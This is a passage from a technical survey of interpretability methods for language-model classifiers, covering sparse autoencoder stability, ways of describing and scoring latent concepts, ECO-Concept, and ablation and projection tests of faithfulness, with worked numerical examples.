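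The unstable units may be the least important for explaining predictions. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable units to make up for their firing less often. Unstable units also tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Still, more than a third of the units in the main TopK setting were neither stable nor unstable, so a concept found in one run may not reappear in the next.

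Much of the instability seems to have the same cause as the many solutions in the worked example, where (2, 2, 2) and (2, 0, −2) could replace the original directions. Individual unstable units rarely reappear in other runs, but together they cover much the same part of the hidden-state space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 ordinary concepts and 20 concepts lying in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but the directions they learned for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Crowding is therefore enough to cause instability, though it may not cause all of it. Bhalla and colleagues explain the instability of curved concepts similarly, since an autoencoder can divide a curved concept in several equally good ways.

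Comparing units across seeds can also catch failures that are not apparent from readable explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with random weights, so the model had learned nothing. Automatic explanations of the units could still score well, but few units were stable across seeds.

These measurements all come from general language models, so the percentages may not apply to a classifier. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller autoencoders agree more across seeds, which favours ClassifSAE because it has only 20 concepts. But they also found that shorter training reduces agreement, and ClassifSAE trains on far less text.

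One remedy is to combine several runs. Gadgil and colleagues tried averaging the reconstructions of autoencoders trained with different seeds, and training each new autoencoder on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct. The combinations gave better reconstructions and were more stable than a single autoencoder of the same total size. However, they leave a human reader with more units to go through, since eight autoencoders the size of SAEfarer's would have 49,152 units. Gerasimov and colleagues avoid this by pooling the units from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping a fixed number of those that recur most often. After brief further training, the resulting autoencoder explained almost as much of the variation as an ordinary one.

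## Putting latent concepts into words and measuring readability

A sparse autoencoder returns numbered units and LACOAT returns numbered clusters, so someone still has to work out what unit 212 or cluster 87 means. Researchers show a concept through its strongest words, its strongest passages, a matching label from a known list, or a written description. One invented concept from a film-review classifier might look like this in each form:

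| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Strongest words | superb, magnetic, commanding, nuanced, brilliant |
| Strongest passages | "She carries every scene"; "A career-best turn from the villain" |
| Matching label | Adjective (96% of the words) |
| Written description | "Praise for the actors' performances" |

### Words, passages and known labels

A word list is quick to read but leaves out the context. Sometimes the concept is clear without it. One autoencoder unit that Li and colleagues found in Pythia-70M has "north", "west", "east" and "South" among its strongest words. Another has "task", "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician", which have nothing obvious in common. For a general language model, a second word list can come from the model's output. Li and colleagues set the hidden state so that one concept is strongly active, then list the tokens that become most likely. For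 the first unit, these include "western", "ward" and "bound". This method doesn't work for a classifier, which outputs only class scores.

Passages show a concept in context. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) collect the 16 passages that most strongly activate each of 36,864 units from SmolLM2, a small general language model. However, these passages can be unrepresentative, as the strongest ones were for the news classifier's Space Shuttle unit.

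Matching clusters to known labels requires no interpretation by the reader. The lists of labels in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) include word endings, capitalisation, a word's position in the sentence, and categories from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. A cluster matches a label if at least 90% of its words have that label. Of Dalvi and colleagues' 1,000 BERT clusters, 30% matched a part of speech and 23% a pattern of capitalisation. Each of the other lists matched fewer than 10%. Annotators had found most of the clusters they checked meaningful, so people evidently recognise many concepts that are on none of the lists.

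A match can also be correct but uninformative, like "adjective" in the table above. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broad groups, the share of matching clusters rose to 50%, but a label such as "noun" doesn't distinguish a cluster of rock bands from a cluster of diseases.

### Descriptions that cover only part of a concept

A language model can read a concept's passages and write a short description of the concept. LACOAT uses ChatGPT to do this for each prediction, but most researchers do it once per concept. Marcílio-Jr and Eler give GPT-5-mini the 16 passages with the active tokens marked and ask for a description that is concise but not too vague. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) compared labels for 500 clusters and found that those from language models were often more consistent and expressive than human ones.

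A well-written description can still be incomplete. One concept studied by Li and colleagues responds to text written in LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific documents. From only a few examples, GPT-4 described the concept as mathematical symbols and markup. The description fit those examples, but the concept also responds to other LaTeX expressions, and GPT-4 failed to predict its activations on new text.

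Precision and recall measure this kind of error. Suppose the LaTeX concept is active in 100 passages, of which 60 contain mathematics and 40 contain only tables or citations. If the description "mathematical symbols" fits those 60 passages and none where the concept is inactive, its precision is 100%, because every passage it fits activates the concept. Its recall is 60%, because it misses the other 40.

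Real descriptions seem to have the same weakness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), a language model used descriptions of autoencoder units to predict which texts would activate each unit, with an average precision of 0.85 and an average recall of 0.64. Its positive predictions were usually right, but it missed about a third of the texts that activated the unit. Some of these misses may be due to errors by the language model rather than flaws in the descriptions.

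A description can also cover everything by listing unrelated things. GPT-5-mini described unit 11714 in SmolLM2 as responding to "short, standalone identifier-like tokens", and the unit's examples include "yaml", the M in "M.V.P.", "eyes" and "nasal". These examples may not share a single concept, although the description suggests that they do. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters out some descriptions of this kind with a language-model judge, whose instructions warn against vague words such as "things" and "terms" and allow a list only if its items share one property.

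Because descriptions go wrong in several ways, *FADE* (2025) combines four scores. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free text with descriptions in a structured language, uses the same four:

- Clarity is high if a language model can use the description to write new texts that activate the concept.
- Responsiveness is high if texts that fit the description better also activate the concept more strongly.
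- Purity is high if the description separates texts that activate the concept from texts that don't.
- Faithfulness, in this framework, is high if strengthening or removing the concept changes the model's output as the description suggests.

*FADE* showed that methods relying on a single score often produce incomplete or misleading descriptions. Larger language models and more examples in the prompt improved the descriptions.

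### Concepts that miss similar texts

Sometimes a concept's description is accurate, but the unit fails to activate on some texts that fit it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably a unit activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a unit and asked for ten similar texts. If the passages are all about watermelons, for example, the model writes new sentences about watermelons. The unit's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

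Tian and colleagues applied this test to an autoencoder with about a million units, trained on the general language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 units with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were similar to the units' own examples, they showed raters 62 of the texts that had failed to activate such units, without saying where the texts came from. The raters called 79% of them indistinguishable from the unit's own examples, compared with 83% for real activating passages.

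Only about 6% of the units that looked clear were this unreliable, but the test probably makes units look better than they are. It excluded rare units and units that stopped responding when their passages were shortened, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled. If a film-review unit for praise of the acting had a sensitivity of 0.5, the explanations for half of the reviews that praise the acting would not mention it.

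The researchers left written descriptions out of GPT-4.1-mini's prompt because adding them in early trials made the new texts less likely to activate the unit. This was apparently because some descriptions were too general.

### Training concepts to be describable

The methods so far find concepts and then describe them. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ECO-Concept, a concept bottleneck model whose concepts are latent. ECO-Concept instead uses a language model's descriptions of the concepts to change them during training.

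The classifier learns a vector for each of 20 concepts. For every word in a text, it calculates an attention weight for each concept. The concepts compete, so most words have substantial weights for only a few of them. A concept's activation is the sum of its weights over the text, and a linear layer predicts the class from the 20 activations alone. Two extra loss terms encourage each concept to pick out similar things across texts, and different concepts to pick out different things.

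Once the classifier works, a second stage of training makes the concepts easier to describe:

1. GPT-4o reads ten passages with the words that the concept attends to marked, and summarises the concept in at most ten words. If the words have nothing in common, it answers that it found no relation.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives the summary and 100 passages without the concept's attention values, and marks each word as related (1) or unrelated (0).
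3. Further training moves the concept's attention towards these marks.
4. GPT-4o summarises the concept again. If the meaning is unchanged, the concept is frozen. Otherwise the process repeats.

The loss for step 3 is the sum of the squared differences between the concept's attention to each word and that word's mark. Suppose a concept's attention is 0.6 for "leads", 0.8 for "superb" and 0.3 for "plot", and its summary is "praise for the acting". GPT-4o-mini marks the words 1, 1 and 0, so the loss is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.29. Training would raise the attention for "leads" and "superb" and lower it for "plot". The loss gives more weight to concepts that matter more to the predictions.

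A concept without a summary gets 0 for every mark, so training suppresses it. This could remove a useful concept just because GPT-4o didn't recognise it. The suppression doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy much, since ECO-Concept classified 93.7% of film reviews correctly, the same as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier.

Sun, Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with the film-review concepts "Family Friendly", "Good Soundtrack" and "Overall Enjoyment". The first two add information to the label "positive", but the third nearly restates it.

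### How people rated ECO-Concept's concepts

Sun, Wang and colleagues compared ECO-Concept with COCKATIEL, ConceptSHAP and ProtoTEx, a classifier that compares texts with learned prototypes. They recruited 42 people for two tests of concept quality. In one test, participants saw a concept's summary and its three strongest passages, then rated the concept from 1 to 5 on consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility. ECO-Concept had the highest average rating on all four criteria in all seven tasks, and ProtoTEx had the lowest ratings in most tasks.

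The other test was intruder detection, in which people saw four highlighted passages and had to pick the one that didn't belong to the concept. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows how often people were right.

| Task | ECO-Concept | COCKATIEL | ConceptSHAP | ProtoTEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 76.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Beer reviews | 75.0% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
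| Hotel reviews | 76.7% | 66.7% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Film reviews | 90.0% | 83.3% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| News topics | 90.0% | 76.7% | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Real and fake news on Twitter | 86.7% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 73.3% |
| Purpose of scientific citations | 70.0% | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Intruder detection is the stronger evidence, because it has a right answer and a fluent summary can't make up for a muddled concept. Each figure is based on about 60 answers, three for each of 20 concepts. ECO-Concept therefore leads COCKATIEL by only one answer each on Twitter news and citations, but by six to eight on restaurants, beer, hotels and news topics.

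Many of ECO-Concept's concepts were still unclear. A language model found a clear meaning in 65% of them for film reviews and 85% for beer reviews. For film reviews, it found one in 35% of COCKATIEL's concepts and 40% of ConceptSHAP's. On Twitter news, ConceptSHAP did better than ECO-Concept (80% against 60%), but only 30% of its concepts were distinct from one another.

The second stage of training may not account for much of ECO-Concept's lead. On average over the seven tasks, 68% of the finished model's concepts are clear, compared with 62% for a version in the paper's ablation study that seems to be the model before that stage.

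People also largely agreed with GPT-4o's summaries, with average ratings of 4.14 to 4.63 out of 5 depending on the task. But they judged each summary against the concept's three strongest passages, which are most likely to fit the summary. As with the LaTeX concept, a summary could score well and still miss much of what activates the concept.

### Scoring a description with simulated activations

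Asking people about thousands of concepts is too expensive, so researchers also use automatic readability scores. The best-known one comes from OpenAI's 2023 work on describing single neurons, and ECO-Concept's second stage is based on it. One language model describes the concept, and a second one reads only the description and a text and guesses the concept's activation on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a*<sub>t</sub> and the guesses *s*<sub>t</sub>,

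*r* = Σ<sub>t</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub> − *ā*)(*s*<sub>t</sub> − *s̄*) / √[Σ<sub>t</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub> − *ā*)² × Σ<sub>t</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub> − *s̄*)²],

where *ā* and *s̄* are the averages. Suppose the true activations on "the", "leads" and "superb" are 0, 2 and 4, and the guesses are 0, 4 and 2. Both averages are 2, the top of the fraction is 4 and the bottom is √(8 × 8) = 8, so the score is 0.5. Guesses of 0, 1 and 2 would score a perfect 1, because the correlation ignores scale.

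Two simpler versions use yes-or-no answers. In detection, the language model predicts whether a passage contains anything that fits the description. In fuzzing, some tokens are already marked, and the model predicts whether they fit. Both need passages that activate the concept and passages that don't, and the way researchers construct these passages can reveal the answer.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for units in GPT-2. Inactive passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average and active ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. On 500 new units, a rule that wasn't given that number still scored higher than the language models, 0.902 compared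 with 0.844.

A high fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence that a description is good, although the language models may not have used the shortcut. When Chen removed it, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of those models, hardly changed. Chen also found no proof that the shortcut had led to units or autoencoders being ranked in the wrong order.

A better check is to shuffle the descriptions among the units. Chen had a commercial model called Jev use descriptions of 49 units to simulate their activations on ordinary web text. The average correlation between simulated and actual activations was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The descriptions clearly contained information about the units, but the simulations were still far from accurate.

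The scores also depend on many choices about how to run the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that these choices together caused more variation than the design of the autoencoder. Detection was the most stable score, and fuzzing was unreliable in every condition. Even when average scores were stable, the ranking of individual units changed with the texts used. A score of 0.80 in one paper and 0.75 in another may therefore not show which concepts are easier to understand.

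An accurate simulation shows only that the description predicts when a concept is active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point about a test in which a network rebuilds a hidden state from its description. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the state, but checking whether it is right about what the state does in the model requires a test such as ablation.

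### EmbCos and ConceptSim

Other automatic scores don't need a description. They assume that a concept is easy to understand if its examples are similar, and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

EmbCos, from Li and colleagues, uses the cosine to compare the embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) of a concept's ten strongest words, including context words whose removal changes the concept's activation most. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

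Suppose a concept's three strongest words have these made-up embeddings: "superb" (3, 4), "stunning" (4, 3) and "excellent" (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5. The cosines are

- superb and stunning: (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96
- superb and excellent: 15 / 25 = 0.60
- stunning and excellent: 20 / 25 = 0.80

and their average is 0.79. If the third word were "parking", with the embedding (4, −3), its cosines with the other two would be 0 and 0.28, and the average would fall to 0.41.

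ConceptSim, which Le Bail and colleagues used to compare ClassifSAE with other methods, does the same for whole sentences. It first separates the sentences that activate a concept from the rest by clustering their activations. Sentence-BERT, a model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, then embeds each activating sentence. For *N* sentences with embeddings *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e*<sub>N</sub>, the score is the average over all pairs:

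ConceptSim = 2 / (*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σ<sub>i<j</sub> cos(*e*<sub>i</sub>, *e*<sub>j</sub>).

Le Bail and colleagues present ConceptSim as a measure of precision only. It doesn't count sentences that should have activated the concept but didn't, because finding those would require labels. A companion score, SentenceSim, measures whether sentences that share more of their five strongest concepts are also more similar. On the two models Le Bail and colleagues plot, sentences with the same strongest concepts were more similar under ClassifSAE than under the other methods.

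### Checking the scores against human ratings

Li and colleagues tested readability scores much as psychologists test questionnaires. They took 200 concepts from Pythia-70M, half single neurons and half autoencoder units, and checked whether each score was consistent and matched human judgments.

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between two runs of the same score on the same concepts. A score needed a reliability of at least 0.9 to pass. EmbCos passed easily because it involves no randomness. The simulated-activation score, which used GPT-4, fell short because GPT-4 can give different answers each time.

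Consistency across data subsets shows whether a concept's score depends on which texts happen to be in the sample. Li and colleagues divided about 328,000 tokens into ten batches and calculated Cronbach's alpha,

α = *J* / (*J* − 1) × (1 − Σ<sub>j</sub> σ<sub>j</sub>² / σ<sub>all</sub>²),

where *J* is the number of batches, σ<sub>j</sub>² is the variance of the concepts' scores in batch *j*, and σ<sub>all</sub>² is the variance of their total scores. With two batches that give every concept the same score, and a variance of 1 in each, the totals have a variance of 4 and α = 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, the totals have a variance of only 2 and α = 0.

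EmbCos passed this test too, again with a minimum of 0.9. Two older scores, UCI and UMass, failed it because they count how often words occur together, which works badly for concepts whose words can replace each other. A sentence about a journey north may well not mention the south, so UCI ranked the compass unit 172nd of the 200 concepts. EmbCos ranked it 1st and the simulated-activation score ranked it 3rd.

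Three people then rated each concept from 1 to 5, once for its input side and once for its output side. They saw ten sentences with the concept's activations, the 20 tokens that affected it most and the 20 output tokens it favoured. Agreement between pairs of raters, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.74 to 0.81 for the input side and 0.72 to 0.77 for the output side. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.77 means two raters put about 88% of concept pairs in the same order.

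The table shows how well two scores agreed with the raters on the input side.

| Measure of agreement | EmbCos | Simulated activations |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Pearson | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Spearman | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues describe EmbCos as a better match than the simulated-activation score, but the two are practically tied. They dropped the simulated-activation score because repeated runs gave different results, and it also cost about $1 per concept. Averaging several runs would make it more consistent and might also bring it closer to the human ratings, since random error lowers a correlation. EmbCos is therefore preferable mainly because it is cheap and repeatable. On the output side, a version of EmbCos based on output tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.80, while the simulated-activation score, which is about inputs, reached only 0.12.

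EmbCos has a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, so it accounts for a little under half of their variation (0.68² = 0.46). That is enough to filter out the least readable of several thousand concepts, but not to decide which of two fairly readable ones is clearer. Li and colleagues recommend human evaluation for rigorous work.

Le Bail and colleagues cite this correlation in support of ConceptSim, but it comes from words in a small general language model. It may not hold for whole sentences in a classifier, because sentences can be similar in topic without sharing the property that activates the concept.

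### Clear concepts with dissimilar examples

A concept might be active on "The acting isn't good", "The parcel never arrived" and "Nobody objected to the verdict". A person can see that all three contain a negation, but sentence embeddings strongly reflect topic, so the three pairwise cosines might be only 0.1, 0.2 and 0, for a ConceptSim of 0.1. Three reviews of the same film could easily score 0.8, even if one praises the acting, one complains about the ticket price and one only summarises the plot.

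EmbCos would probably do better on negation, since "not", "never" and "nobody" have related embeddings. It would do no better on sarcasm, because sentences like "Lovely, another sequel" and "What a treat, my train is late again" have no typical words in common, even though most readers would recognise the tone.

This is a serious weakness for explaining sentiment classifiers, because negation and sarcasm can reverse the meaning of everything else in a review. A method that found a clean sarcasm concept would get lower scores on both measures as a result. Some of the concepts with low ConceptSim in Le Bail and colleagues' comparison may be of this kind, while others may be incoherent, and the score can't be used to distinguish them. ConceptSim is probably fairer for news topics, where the classifier usually needs to recognise similar subject matter.

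Similarity scores can also be too high. A concept whose strongest words are "superb", "Superb" and "superbly" would score close to 1, but a reader would learn little more from it than from seeing the word "superb" highlighted. The compass unit has the same problem, since its strongest words include "north", "North" and "northern". Li and colleagues call this pattern "seemingly redundant yet interesting" and note that nobody knows whether the model treats these words as the same.

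Their human ratings don't establish how useful such concepts are. Raters were told to give high marks to concepts with a shared topic, grammatical role or word form, such as a set of suffixes. A group of near-duplicates meets these criteria whether or not it helps anyone understand a prediction.

Simulated activations can in principle handle negation and sarcasm, because a language model can recognise both from a description. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends a more direct test, which is to treat each description as a hypothesis and choose texts that test its claim. For example, a unit for a particular word may stop responding when that word is replaced, but a unit for a grammatical property should keep responding to different words that preserve the property.

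One could test a supposed negation unit by comparing "The acting is good" with "The acting isn't good", then repeating this with sentences about parcels and verdicts. The unit should be active only on the second sentence of each pair. It should also respond to "The acting is hardly good", which has no "not". If it doesn't, "the word 'not'" is a better description than "negation".

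## Testing faithfulness by changing the hidden state

A unit that represents negation may be clear to a reader and still have no effect on the classifier. Researchers test for such an effect by removing the concept (ablation), replacing the hidden state with its reconstruction, or moving the hidden state a tiny step along the concept's direction (nudging).

The label-flip rate is the simplest measure of the effect, but it doesn't capture changes in confidence, so Le Bail and colleagues also calculate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If removing a concept changes the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the distance is 0.3 but the label stays the same. A change from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.52) flips the label with a distance of only 0.04. In their comparison, the methods ranked in the same order on both measures.

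### What each test measures

Li and colleagues define nudging as taking the small, fixed-length step that most increases the concept's activation. If the activation is *v* · *h*, that step points along *v*. Dividing the resulting change in a class score by the step's length gives the directional derivative that TCAV uses, although TCAV keeps only its sign.

Nudging measures how sensitive the score is to a concept, while removal measures how much the concept contributes. Suppose the positive score is 5 times the activation of concept 1 plus the activation of concept 2, and a review has activations of 0.1 and 4. Concept 1 ranks higher under nudging because the score changes by 5 per unit of its activation, compared with 1 for concept 2. But removing concept 2 lowers the score by 4, while removing concept 1 lowers it by only 0.5, so concept 2 ranks higher under removal.

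Reconstruction tests the whole set of concepts, so it can succeed even when no single concept matters. In Le Bail and colleagues' film review results, ConceptSHAP recovered more than 99% of three models' predictions, yet removing its concepts one at a time flipped 0.00% of the labels. The concepts were probably so redundant that the others could always make up for the missing one.

Removing several concepts together can reveal such redundancy. Le Bail and colleagues did this for a news classifier. They first removed a quarter of the concepts associated with a class, which reduced accuracy less for an ordinary autoencoder than for ClassifSAE. Once they had removed all the concepts for a class, accuracy had fallen by about the same amount with both methods.

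### Removing a concept by projection

Removal should change as little else as possible. Li and colleagues therefore look for the vector *h*′ that is closest to *h* but has zero activation, so *v* · *h*′ = 0. A Lagrange multiplier λ combines the squared distance and this condition in one expression:

‖*h*′ − *h*‖² + λ(*v* · *h*′).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to *h*′ is zero:

2(*h*′ − *h*) + λ*v* = 0, so *h*′ = *h* − (λ/2)*v*.

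The change must therefore lie along *v*. Putting this *h*′ into the condition gives *v* · *h* − (λ/2)(*v* · *v*) = 0, so λ/2 = (*v* · *h*) / (*v* · *v*) and

*h*′ = *h* − ((*v* · *h*) / (*v* · *v*)) *v*.

This is a projection onto the surface at right angles to *v*. The table compares it with subtracting *v*, for *v* = (2, 1).

| Hidden state | Activation | After projection | After subtracting *v* | Activation after subtracting *v* |
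|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 10 | (−1, 2) | (1, 3) | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | (0.2, −0.4) | (−1, −1) | −3 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | (−1, 2) | (−3, 1) | −5 |

Projection always brings the activation to 0. Subtraction always lowers it by *v* · *v* = 5, which is too little for the first state and too much for the second. Subtraction also changes the third state, which didn't contain the concept. Doubling the length of *v* would double the amount subtracted but wouldn't affect the projection.

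Anyone who uses subtraction therefore has to choose how much to subtract. *NeuroFaith* (2025), which tests whether language models' explanations of their own classifications are faithful, subtracts difference-in-means vectors multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. The upper limit is meant to keep the model from breaking down.

Many sparse autoencoder units have a constant *b* and are active only when *v* · *h* + *b* is positive, where *v* is the unit's vector and *h* is the hidden state. To remove a concept, Li and colleagues subtract ((*v* · *h* + *b*) / (*v* · *v*)) *v* from the hidden state if the unit is active, and leave the state unchanged otherwise. For example, if *v* = (2, 1), *b* = −5 and *h* = (3, 4), the activation is 10 − 5 = 5, and removing the concept gives (3, 4) − (2, 1) = (1, 3).

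Projection can also remove part of another concept. Suppose praise for the acting has the direction (1, 0) and praise for the ending has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A review with strengths of 2 for acting and 1 for the ending has the hidden state (2.6, 0.8). Setting the strength of the acting concept to zero leaves (0.6, 0.8), so the ending concept is intact. Projecting out the acting direction leaves (0, 0.8), which removes part of the ending concept as well.

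Le Bail and colleagues set a concept's strength to zero and compare the resulting prediction with the prediction from the full reconstruction. They avoid mistaking reconstruction error for an effect of the concept, because both reconstructions contain the same error.

### LACOAT's subtraction test

To test LACOAT on RoBERTa, Yu and colleagues took the cluster that LACOAT ranked most important for each text, averaged its training vectors, and subtracted this average from the text's last-layer [CLS] vector. As a control, they repeated the subtraction with five random vectors of the same length and averaged the results.

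| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy without cluster mean | Labels flipped | Accuracy without random vector | Labels flipped by random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 96.09% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 91.93% | 0.13% |
| MNLI (inference) | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 88.12% | 0.55% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the cluster vector plays a crucial role in the model's decisions. The difference from the control is certainly large. (The small differences between the original and random accuracies can't all be right, since flipping 0.13% of labels cannot change accuracy by 0.38 points. The original accuracies may come from a different set of texts.)

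However, the test results may be much weaker evidence about individual concepts than they appear. Clustering groups vectors that are close together, so a text's [CLS] vector is probably close to the mean of its cluster. Suppose the vector is (6, 8) and the mean is (5.5, 8.2). Subtracting the mean leaves (0.5, −0.2), and the length falls from 10 to about 0.54. The classification head would probably misclassify many texts when their vectors are so close to zero, whatever the cluster was about.

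Projecting out (5.5, 8.2) wouldn't solve this problem, because it also leaves a vector about 0.53 long. The problem arises because the mean contains everything the texts in the cluster have in common. For a cluster of reviews that praise the acting, this includes what all film reviews share and what all positive reviews share, as well as the praise for the acting.

The random control has the opposite problem, because it barely changes anything the classifier uses. RoBERTa's hidden states have 768 numbers, and the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√768 = 0.036. Suppose the label depends on a single direction, and a positive review's hidden state has length 10 and a component of 4 along that direction. A random vector of length 10 typically has a component of only 0.36, so subtracting it leaves the review clearly positive. Subtracting the cluster mean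 flips the label if its component is 4.1, but subtracting the mean of a cluster about endings, with a component of 4.2, would flip it too.

### Which results fit this objection

The accuracies for sentiment (56%) and toxicity (52%) are consistent with a head that receives no useful input, which would score about 50% on two equally common classes. Yu and colleagues don't give the class balance of the texts they used, and the match would be a coincidence if one class were much more common. A faithful concept that carried all the evidence for the class could produce the same accuracies, so they don't distinguish between the two interpretations.

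This is also consistent with the finding that 95% of RoBERTa's last-layer sentiment clusters and 99% of its toxicity clusters mostly contained one class. Subtracting such a cluster's mean removes evidence for the class along with whatever is specific to the cluster. In the later comparison of LACOAT with k-means and VQLC, removing the concepts found by each method had almost the same effect on RoBERTa's confidence, as one would expect if any group of nearby vectors has roughly the same mean.

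The MNLI result does not fit because accuracy stayed at 82%, whereas an empty vector should reduce it to about a third if the three classes are equally common. The clusters contained information about the classes, since 82% of them belonged mostly to one class. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that this information is spread over several clusters. MNLI vectors may also lie further from their cluster means, so that subtraction leaves more behind. The paper doesn't report these distances, but it would be easy to calculate the average share of each vector's length that remains after subtraction.

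### Stronger controls

The most useful control would be to subtract the mean of another cluster from the same class. If subtracting the acting cluster's mean flips many more labels than subtracting the endings cluster's mean, something specific to the acting cluster affects the predictions. If both flip 44% of labels, the test shows only that the classifier uses evidence for "positive".

Another cluster's mean is a much stricter control than a random vector because real hidden states resemble each other. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found an average cosine similarity of about 0.42 between real hidden states, even after subtracting the autoencoder's constant offset. Random directions would average 0.

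*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) also provides a control that doesn't require clusters. It changes a hidden state using the difference between two other real states. A step from the original state towards another would include the negative of the original, so it would partly shrink the state, much as subtracting a cluster mean does. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) calls differences between real states its most stringent control, because these differences vary in the same directions as real states but don't come from texts paired by concept.

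One could check for shrinking directly by scaling the [CLS] vector to its length after subtraction without changing its direction. If this flips as many labels as subtraction does, no concept is needed to explain the subtraction result. One could also subtract only what distinguishes the cluster from the rest of its class, which is the cluster mean minus the class mean. Yu and colleagues tried none of these tests.

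Garg and colleagues later changed LACOAT's test by removing the concept by projection and measuring the effect with a probe, a separate classifier trained on the hidden states. When they removed sparse autoencoder concepts on news topics, probe accuracy ranged from 13% in one model to 90% in another. A fall in probe accuracy shows that the concept's direction contained information about the label, but not that the original classifier used that information.

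### Why averages over all texts undervalue rare concepts

A concept that occurs in few texts can change few labels, no matter how decisive it is in those texts. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 film reviews:

| Concept | Reviews that activate it | Labels flipped by removing it | Conditional rate | Global rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a child actor | 20 | 16 | 80% | 1.6% |
| General enthusiasm | 500 | 50 | 10% | 5% |

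The global rate divides the flips by all 1,000 reviews, while the conditional rate divides them by only the reviews that activate the concept. General enthusiasm looks three times as important as praise for a child actor by the global rate, but the praise is eight times as important by the conditional rate. Le Bail and colleagues take the distinction from causal inference, where the two figures are called the average treatment effect and the average treatment effect on the treated.

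The choice between conditional and global flip rates makes a large difference in the paper's results. For Pythia-1B on news topics, ClassifSAE had a conditional flip rate of 22.1%, slightly higher than HI-Concept's 20.5%. But ClassifSAE's concepts were active in 8.1% of the texts on average, and HI-Concept's in 47.5%. If removing an inactive concept changes nothing, the global rates would be roughly 1.8% for ClassifSAE and 9.7% for HI-Concept, about five times as high.

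The conditional rate is more relevant for explaining a single prediction, where the concepts active in that text matter, while the global rate is needed to find out what drives most of a model's decisions. The conditional rate is also less reliable for very rare concepts. If a concept is active in four texts and removing it flips three labels, its rate is 75%, but one more or one fewer flipped label would change it by 25 points.

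Li and colleagues weight each token's effect by the concept's activation. Tokens where the concept is most active therefore count the most, and tokens where it is inactive don't count at all. The result resembles a conditional average, but it may understate the importance of a concept that is often weakly active and still decisive.

### How well faithfulness measures agree

Nudging and removal would at least rank concepts similarly if they measured the same thing. Li and colleagues checked this with the 200 Pythia-70M concepts from their readability tests. They combined the two kinds of change with four measures of the effect: the training loss, the difference between the output distributions, the score of the predicted token and the score of the correct token.

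That gives eight combinations, but they left out nudging with output distributions because it was too slow to calculate, and nudging with training loss because its results depended too much on which texts were in the sample. Agreement among the remaining six averaged about 0.5 on Kendall's τ. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means that two measures put 75% of concept pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

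Measures agreed more if they used the same kind of change or measured its effect in the same way. For example, the scores of the predicted and correct tokens gave similar results, because the two tokens are often the same. So part of the agreement comes from overlap between the measures. Results were similar at other layers of Pythia and in GPT-2, but Li and colleagues didn't test a fine-tuned classifier.

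Because the measures agree only modestly, a method that scores best on one may well not score best on another. A claim that one method is more faithful is much stronger if it holds for both nudging and removal.

### The case against removal tests

Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that removal tests are too unreliable to use. They study image models, where researchers remove concepts by greying out pixels, filling in the background, or setting a concept's strength to zero.

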